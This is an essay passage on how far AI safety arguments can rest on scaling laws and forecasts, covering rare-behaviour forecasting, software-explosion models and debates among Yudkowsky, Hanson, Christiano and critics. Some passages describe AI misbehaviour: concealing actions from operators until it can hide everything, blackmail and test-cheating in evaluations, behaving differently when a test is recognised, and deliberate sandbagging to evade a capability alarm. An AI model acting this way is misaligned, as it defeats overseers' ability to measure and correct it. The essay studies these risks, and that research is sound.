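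Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of behavior such as helping with dangerous chemical syntheses and choosing power-seeking actions, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used to fit the forecasts. Most of the forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. They are crude compared with loss forecasts, but accurate enough for a developer to know whether to expect one failure or a thousand. The method also has better theoretical support than the scaling laws. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, predicts a straight line of this kind for a broad class of distributions.

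The theory doesn't guarantee that the sample has reached the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and an attacker who searches for bad queries breaks this assumption. A change to the model requires new measurements.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might fear the reverse. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use. Tests can therefore be a fair guide to which model is safer while giving the wrong rate of misbehavior, and a method that extrapolates rates needs accurate ones.

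Forecasting from small models to large ones is less reliable, because it depends on the links that Jones and colleagues avoided. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict AI agents' benchmark scores and checked them against known results. Some methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date, and others first predicted a general measure of ability. These methods can help estimate when a model will be able to do something dangerous. They don't estimate how often it will do so, and the four Claude audits are too few, and too confounded by test awareness, to extrapolate from.

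### Runaway software progress

Some researchers expect AI systems to improve AI software so quickly that progress explodes even on a fixed stock of chips. Plans for pacing AI development are partly a response to this possibility. Davidson explains that many models of such an explosion depend on a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each software improvement speeds up research enough to more than offset the next one being harder to find. In a simple version of these models, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 21 percent less time than the last, and with r at 0.8 it takes 19 percent more.

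People estimate r from the past, when compute was growing, and apply it to a future in which compute stays fixed. This causes a problem if new methods work better at larger scale. Suppose an invention cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.1 when it first appears, but by a factor of 4 after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Crediting the full factor of 4 to the invention overstates what researchers would have gained without the extra chips. Measured in logarithms, as growth rates are, the overstatement is more than fourteenfold.

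Davidson agrees that this counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each new model with methods that are only months old. In the earlier hypothetical example, the measured gain was 3.3 with the extra compute and 2.5 without it. The extra compute therefore makes the measured growth rate, and with it r, about 31 percent too high, and correcting for this lowers r by 24 percent. The table applies that correction to two values of r, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

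| Measured r | Corrected r | Months to a 32-fold gain, measured r | Months to a 32-fold gain, corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 20 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 0.91 | 24 | 34 |

The correction reverses the conclusion only if the measured r lies between 1 and about 1.3. The best measured case of scale dependence suggests an even smaller correction. On the second text collection used by Chen and colleagues, the multiplier for the growing transformer increased by only about 5 percent with each tripling of compute. But this is only one design, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers depended far more on scale. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

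The method also relies on the exponent of the scaling curve for last year's methods. To find the gain of 3.3, a company has to extrapolate that curve from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If the true exponent is 0.11 and the company uses 0.10, it will conclude that the old methods would have needed 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP and that the gain was 4.2. That raises r by 19 percent, compared with 31 percent for the error that Davidson examines.

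An estimate of r also has to stay valid once AI systems do most of the research, which is where past data help least. Infobae reports that Claude has led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August 2026 and has taken some part in more than 90 percent. Pachocki thinks there may be a step change when AI takes over algorithmic research on pretraining, and that a rapid series of advances could come as soon as 2027, as happened in mathematics once OpenAI's models reached a loss of about 0.76. An r estimated from years of mostly human research might then be too low. It might also be too high if experiments need more chips and the supply is fixed, and the scaling laws would not reveal either error.

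### How much each proposal would lose

The ranking below starts with the proposal that would lose most if these regularities failed. Compute thresholds come first because they use a fixed number to represent every step from compute to danger. The software argument covers the same steps, but researchers can re-estimate r whenever new data arrive.

| Proposal | If exponents change | If coefficients change | If the link from loss to capability changes |
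|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute thresholds | A moderate loss. The gain from a new method depends on scale, so no single correction to the threshold works. | Almost everything, unless regulators keep revising the number. | A large loss, because a model below the threshold can become much more capable through later training. |
| 2. Runaway software progress | A moderate loss. An exponent wrong by a tenth can change r by about a fifth. | Little, if the change is measured, since r is partly an estimate of how fast coefficients improve. | A large loss. Lower loss has to make AI systems better at research for progress to feed on itself. |
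| 3. Limits on loss | Little. Developers reach the limit at a different time or cost. | Little, for the same reason. | Almost everything, because the limit no longer corresponds to any particular level of ability. |
| 4. Forecasts of rare behavior | Nothing for a finished model, although an error in the method's own exponent, k, matters a lot. | Nothing for a finished model. | Nothing for a finished model, but a large loss if the forecast comes from smaller models. |

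## Can a safety argument rest on a regularity that no theory explains?

Loss limits, compute thresholds and forecasts of rare behavior rely partly on fitted curves that nobody can derive from first principles. People who work on AI safety have disagreed since at least 2008 about how far to trust such curves. The dispute was originally about economic growth and computer chips, but most of its arguments apply equally to neural networks.

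### Trends and what produces them

*Friendliness Factors* (Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2008) is part of a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson argued from history that growth had jumped to a faster rate with animal brains, then humans, farming and industry. The intervals between these jumps suggested to him that another was due, after which output would double every week to month. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual change, in which each new technology gives inventors a starting point for the next.

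Yudkowsky objected to extending a trend past a change in whatever produces it. Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, had held for decades, and Yudkowsky was willing to extend it from 2008 to 2015 because human engineers would still be designing the chips. But if AI systems that think a million times faster took over the design work, Yudkowsky thought one could conclude only that progress should speed up, and declined to say by how much.

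This rule fits the regularities in deep learning fairly well. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a ten-thousandfold range of compute, but the company used the same methods throughout, and the forecast held. Capability trends depend on how fast people do research, and METR found that Anthropic's trend sped up after AI began doing part of that research. If METR is right about the cause, Yudkowsky got the direction right 18 years in advance, but his argument would not have helped anyone who needed a rate or a date.

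It is also hard to agree on whether the causes have changed. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, one character says that after seeing many people sleep for eight hours we can expect the same of a new person, but should be less confident about a cat. Another asks what would stop a software manager from claiming that their project differs from all others as a cat differs from a human. The first answers that such managers are fools, which doesn't help judge a dispute between sensible people. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side picks the past cases that support its forecast.

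Hanson preferred concepts that economists had already used on many problems over ones that Yudkowsky had worked out alone. *Test Near, Apply Far* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarizes Hanson's advice as checking that an abstraction is useful in nearby cases before applying it to distant ones. The advice is sound, but success in nearby cases is evidence about a distant case only if the same causes operate in both.

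### Gradual causes with sudden effects

Even if the causes stay the same, their effects can change abruptly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this in response to an essay by Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had argued that a slightly weaker AI would come before an incredibly intelligent one and would already transform the economy. He argued that people would have some warning, because world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

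Yudkowsky accepted that there is always a precursor but denied that it must have nearly as much effect as what follows it. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10 percent of humanity's impact on the world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo added little to existing techniques but still broke the trend in how well computers played. An AI's behavior could also change suddenly even if its abilities improved gradually. If it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators, it would have a reason to wait, and that reason would disappear once it could hide everything.

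Christiano's best argument against the chimpanzee example is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly, so it should improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because it includes no curve relating technical progress to impact. That criticism is fair, but Yudkowsky's examples don't provide such a curve for AI either. They show that jumps are possible, as do exact-match scores.

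Sudden effects can still be predictable. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, which was not quite able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so. But this didn't surprise the physicists who built it. If each neutron produces k new ones on average, every neutron from an outside source leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, and it grows without limit as k approaches 1. Its reciprocal, 1 − k, falls steadily to zero. Enrico Fermi's group plotted a quantity of this kind as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and worked out in advance which layer would start the reaction. Theory had told them what to plot, and nobody has an equally good theory for dangerous abilities in AI.

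The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt also used uranium as an example in a 2022 series of essays, *More Is Different for AI*. A small amount does nothing special, but enough of it packed together produces a nuclear reaction. Steinhardt expected future AI systems to differ in kind from current ones, and concluded that thought experiments deserve some weight alongside measured trends. But he argued that empirical findings often generalize surprisingly far, even across such changes, if researchers think carefully about what might prevent the findings from generalizing. This seems the most reasonable of the positions so far, although researchers must still work out the possible obstacles case by case.

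### The demand for evidence

Critics of Yudkowsky argue that thought experiments have already had too much influence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will have aims alien to ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. All three critics had earlier worked on the refit of the Chinchilla data.

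Barnett and colleagues mainly object that a theory of how training shapes AI systems should make predictions about the systems we already have. If it predicts only what superintelligent systems will do, nobody can test it in time. Yudkowsky and Soares offer six lines of evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behavior is recognizably human, which counts against alien drives. They also reject the book's analogy between training and evolution. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. What a network learns should therefore follow its training more closely.

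They expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, finding faults and fixing them. Language models became much more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also expect a long period in which AI systems resemble Microsoft, which no one can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. Developers would still be able to correct problems that appear during that period.

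The demand for testable predictions is reasonable, but the case for gradual repair also extrapolates from an unexplained trend. The models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 differed enormously in size and ability, but none could have stopped OpenAI from correcting it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everything changes once a model can. The trend therefore has the same weakness as Dulong and Petit's law, whose thirteen test cases did not vary the quantity that determines where the law fails. A long intermediate period would provide the missing tests, but Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether there will be one.

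Some people who share Yudkowsky's pessimism compare such tests to making a future dictator the mock ruler of a town. The townspeople can still remove him, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. The comparison shows a real gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that the dictator would behave badly.

Commenters on the essay raised two further objections. One argued that if a behavior should appear only in very capable systems, its absence from weaker ones proves little, and that when researchers produce it in a laboratory, people dismiss the setting as artificial. This is right, but anyone who relies on it should say how capable a system must be before the behavior appears, because otherwise no result could count against their claim. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could be dangerous without having alien preferences, as a selfish superintelligent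 human would be. For a safety argument, this largely answers the reply that the observed misbehavior is human-like.

### What a theory might add

Simon and colleagues expect a theory that would make some of these disputes easier to settle. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion, and give five lines of evidence that it is emerging:

| Line of evidence | Example |
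|---|---|
| Simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly | A deep network with its nonlinear steps removed learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then weaker ones. |
| Informative limits | Infinitely wide networks have a lazy and a rich regime. |
| Simple empirical laws | Loss follows scaling laws, and sharpness settles at the edge of stability. |
| Theories of training settings | Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, while halving the number of steps, barely changes the path of plain stochastic gradient descent. |
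| Behavior common to different systems | Image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. |

The last line matters most for safety arguments, because it concerns whether a finding about one system applies to another. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models improve. But they note that the apparent similarity depends heavily on the measure used, and that nobody knows how widely it holds.

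Proponents of a theory of deep learning hope it will give safety work firmer foundations. A technology is hard to regulate when no one can describe it clearly, and a theory could identify the variables that matter. It could also help mechanistic interpretability, the effort to find the working parts inside trained networks. Researchers in that field often assume, for example, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's activations, and a theory might show when that is true. Proponents also want the theory to be "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops working, which is information that a scaling law fitted to past runs does not provide.

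Simon and colleagues concede that no framework can yet robustly predict scaling exponents from the data and architecture across realistic settings, though they see recent progress. They list this among ten problems that they expect a theory to solve in the next decade. That may be late for safety decisions, since Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Simon and colleagues think AI working alone is unlikely to work out the theory suddenly. They add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory that humans can follow in any case.

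A reviewer on the forum LessWrong thought the argument that some theory will exist was stronger than the argument that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer took back part of the criticism a few days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. The reviewer had seen μP, the recipe for transferring settings from narrow networks to wide ones, as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but Yang had built on earlier studies of how signals pass through random networks. The reviewer now accepts that this line of research has made cumulative progress and that experiments have confirmed its predictions.

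The reviewer still considers it far from established that a theory will explain why large networks generalize, why some architectures work or which features a network learns. In the comments, the reviewer says that μP is the main or only concrete application of deep learning theory so far, and that it is not itself relevant to safety. The second post therefore gives more reason to expect a theory, but little more reason to expect that it will help with safety. Simon and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that theories of small parts of deep learning can be useful before anyone explains a whole language model.

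### What induction needs

Each of these positions is compatible with relying on an unexplained law where people have already tested it. Suppose a company has forecast the losses of 19 training runs and now forecasts a twentieth. If the new run is of the same kind as the others, so that each of the twenty was equally likely to have the largest error, the new forecast has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst so far. After n forecasts, the chance for the next one is 1/(n + 1), and calculating it requires no theory of learning.

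A safety argument based on an unexplained regularity requires that nothing sets the new run apart from earlier ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Developers usually fail to meet this condition, because they use scaling laws to predict runs larger than any they have done. They could instead treat each increase in scale as a case, so that predicting a run of 10^26 FLOP from runs of 10^24 is the same kind of task as predicting one of 10^22 from runs of 10^20. A good record on small models would then support forecasts for large ones, but only if nothing new happens at the larger scale. A sharp break in a scaling curve can be undetectable at a tenth of the scale where it occurs.

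The public record is short if only large runs count. The forecasts for GPT-4 and for the Marin team's largest model both succeeded, but even if the runs are exchangeable, a third forecast has a one in three chance of having the largest error of the three. Extending the law further requires evidence about whatever is about to change. Developers can get this evidence by varying that factor in smaller experiments, or by showing that the causes of the law don't depend on it.

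Incomplete theories can help here even though they disagree. Between them, they imply that several changes could alter a scaling law's exponent, such as text with different statistics or layers that build on one another. A cautious developer can retest the law after any of these changes without deciding which theory is right. The pessimistic induction suggests that every current theory may be wrong, so the list of changes is probably incomplete.

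How far a law extends also depends on how much accuracy its users need. Because of relativity, clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level, which is less than one part in a billion. Light travels about 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds, so a navigation system that ignored relativity would soon be useless. Newton's mechanics is still accurate enough to put the same satellites into orbit. Similarly, a scaling law can be accurate enough to plan a budget but not to decide whether a model is safe to release.

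### A safety argument, rewritten

In an invented example, a company tests its models on tasks that involve breaking into computer networks, and will require much stronger safeguards once a model completes 10 percent of them. Its latest model, trained with 10^25 FLOP, completes 1 percent. Among its earlier models, the odds of success roughly tripled with each tenfold increase in compute. The next model will use a hundred times as much compute, so the company expects the odds to rise ninefold, from 1:99 to 1:11, which is a success rate of about 8 percent. It concludes that its present safeguards are sufficient.

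The trend may be real, but the company hasn't said when it would stop relying on it. The following version does:

| Part | What the company commits itself to |
|---|---|
| Claim | The next model will complete fewer than 10 percent of the tasks. |
| Domain | The claim covers models with the same architecture, optimizer, kind of data, ratio of tokens to parameters, reinforcement learning and tools as before, and up to 20 times the compute of the latest model. |
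| Error margin | The odds of success may rise sixfold with each tenfold increase in compute, the largest rise in any earlier step. |
| Warning signs | The loss leaves its forecast range, or a version saved halfway through training completes at least 34 of 800 tasks. |
| Fallback | The company stops training and gives nobody access to the model until stronger safeguards, which it has already built and tested, are working. |

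A regulator could check each of these commitments without choosing between theories of deep learning, but they are a heavy burden on the company, which first has to accept a smaller model. For the model to complete 10 percent of the tasks, its odds of success must rise elevenfold. If the odds triple with each tenfold increase in compute, that takes about 150 times the compute, but if they rise sixfold, it takes only about 22 times. The planned hundredfold increase could therefore produce a model that completes 27 percent of the tasks, so the company has to settle for about a fifth of the compute it wanted.

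The company also has to keep its methods fixed, which may be harder. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, so an argument that excludes new methods would cover few of the models that companies want to build. Suppose a new architecture reduces loss as much as tripling compute would. The company might count it as a threefold increase in compute, leaving room for a further increase of about sevenfold. But this assumes that the architecture also improves hacking ability as much as tripling compute would, which the company would have to test on smaller models.

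Detecting the warning sign requires a large test. Halfway through training, the model has used ten times the compute of its predecessor. It should complete about 2.9 percent of the tasks if the odds have tripled and 5.7 percent if they have risen sixfold. With 100 tasks, that is about three successes or six, a difference that could easily be luck. With 800 independent tasks and an alarm at 34 successes, the company would have about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm if the odds had tripled, and about the same chance of missing a sixfold rise. Repeating a few tasks many times would not help much, because models often succeed at a given task every time or never. The half-trained model also has to go through the same reinforcement learning as a finished one, or its score will be too low to compare.

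The fallback undercuts the argument's original purpose, which was to show that the company did not need stronger safeguards yet. The company must now build them before it knows whether it will use them. It still avoids the drawbacks of running them, such as slower service and refusals of legitimate requests. The safeguards also have to work if the forecast is wrong, so the company can't design them assuming that the model will complete only a few percent of the tasks.

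Like the AI in Yudkowsky's example that hides what it is doing, a model could still recognize the test and deliberately do badly. It would then stay below 34 successes, and the warning would fail just when the company needed it. Pretraining loss is harder to fake, because training corrects poor predictions, but it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The rewritten argument therefore works only for models that can't conceal their abilities or defeat the fallback, and the company needs separate evidence that its next model can do neither.
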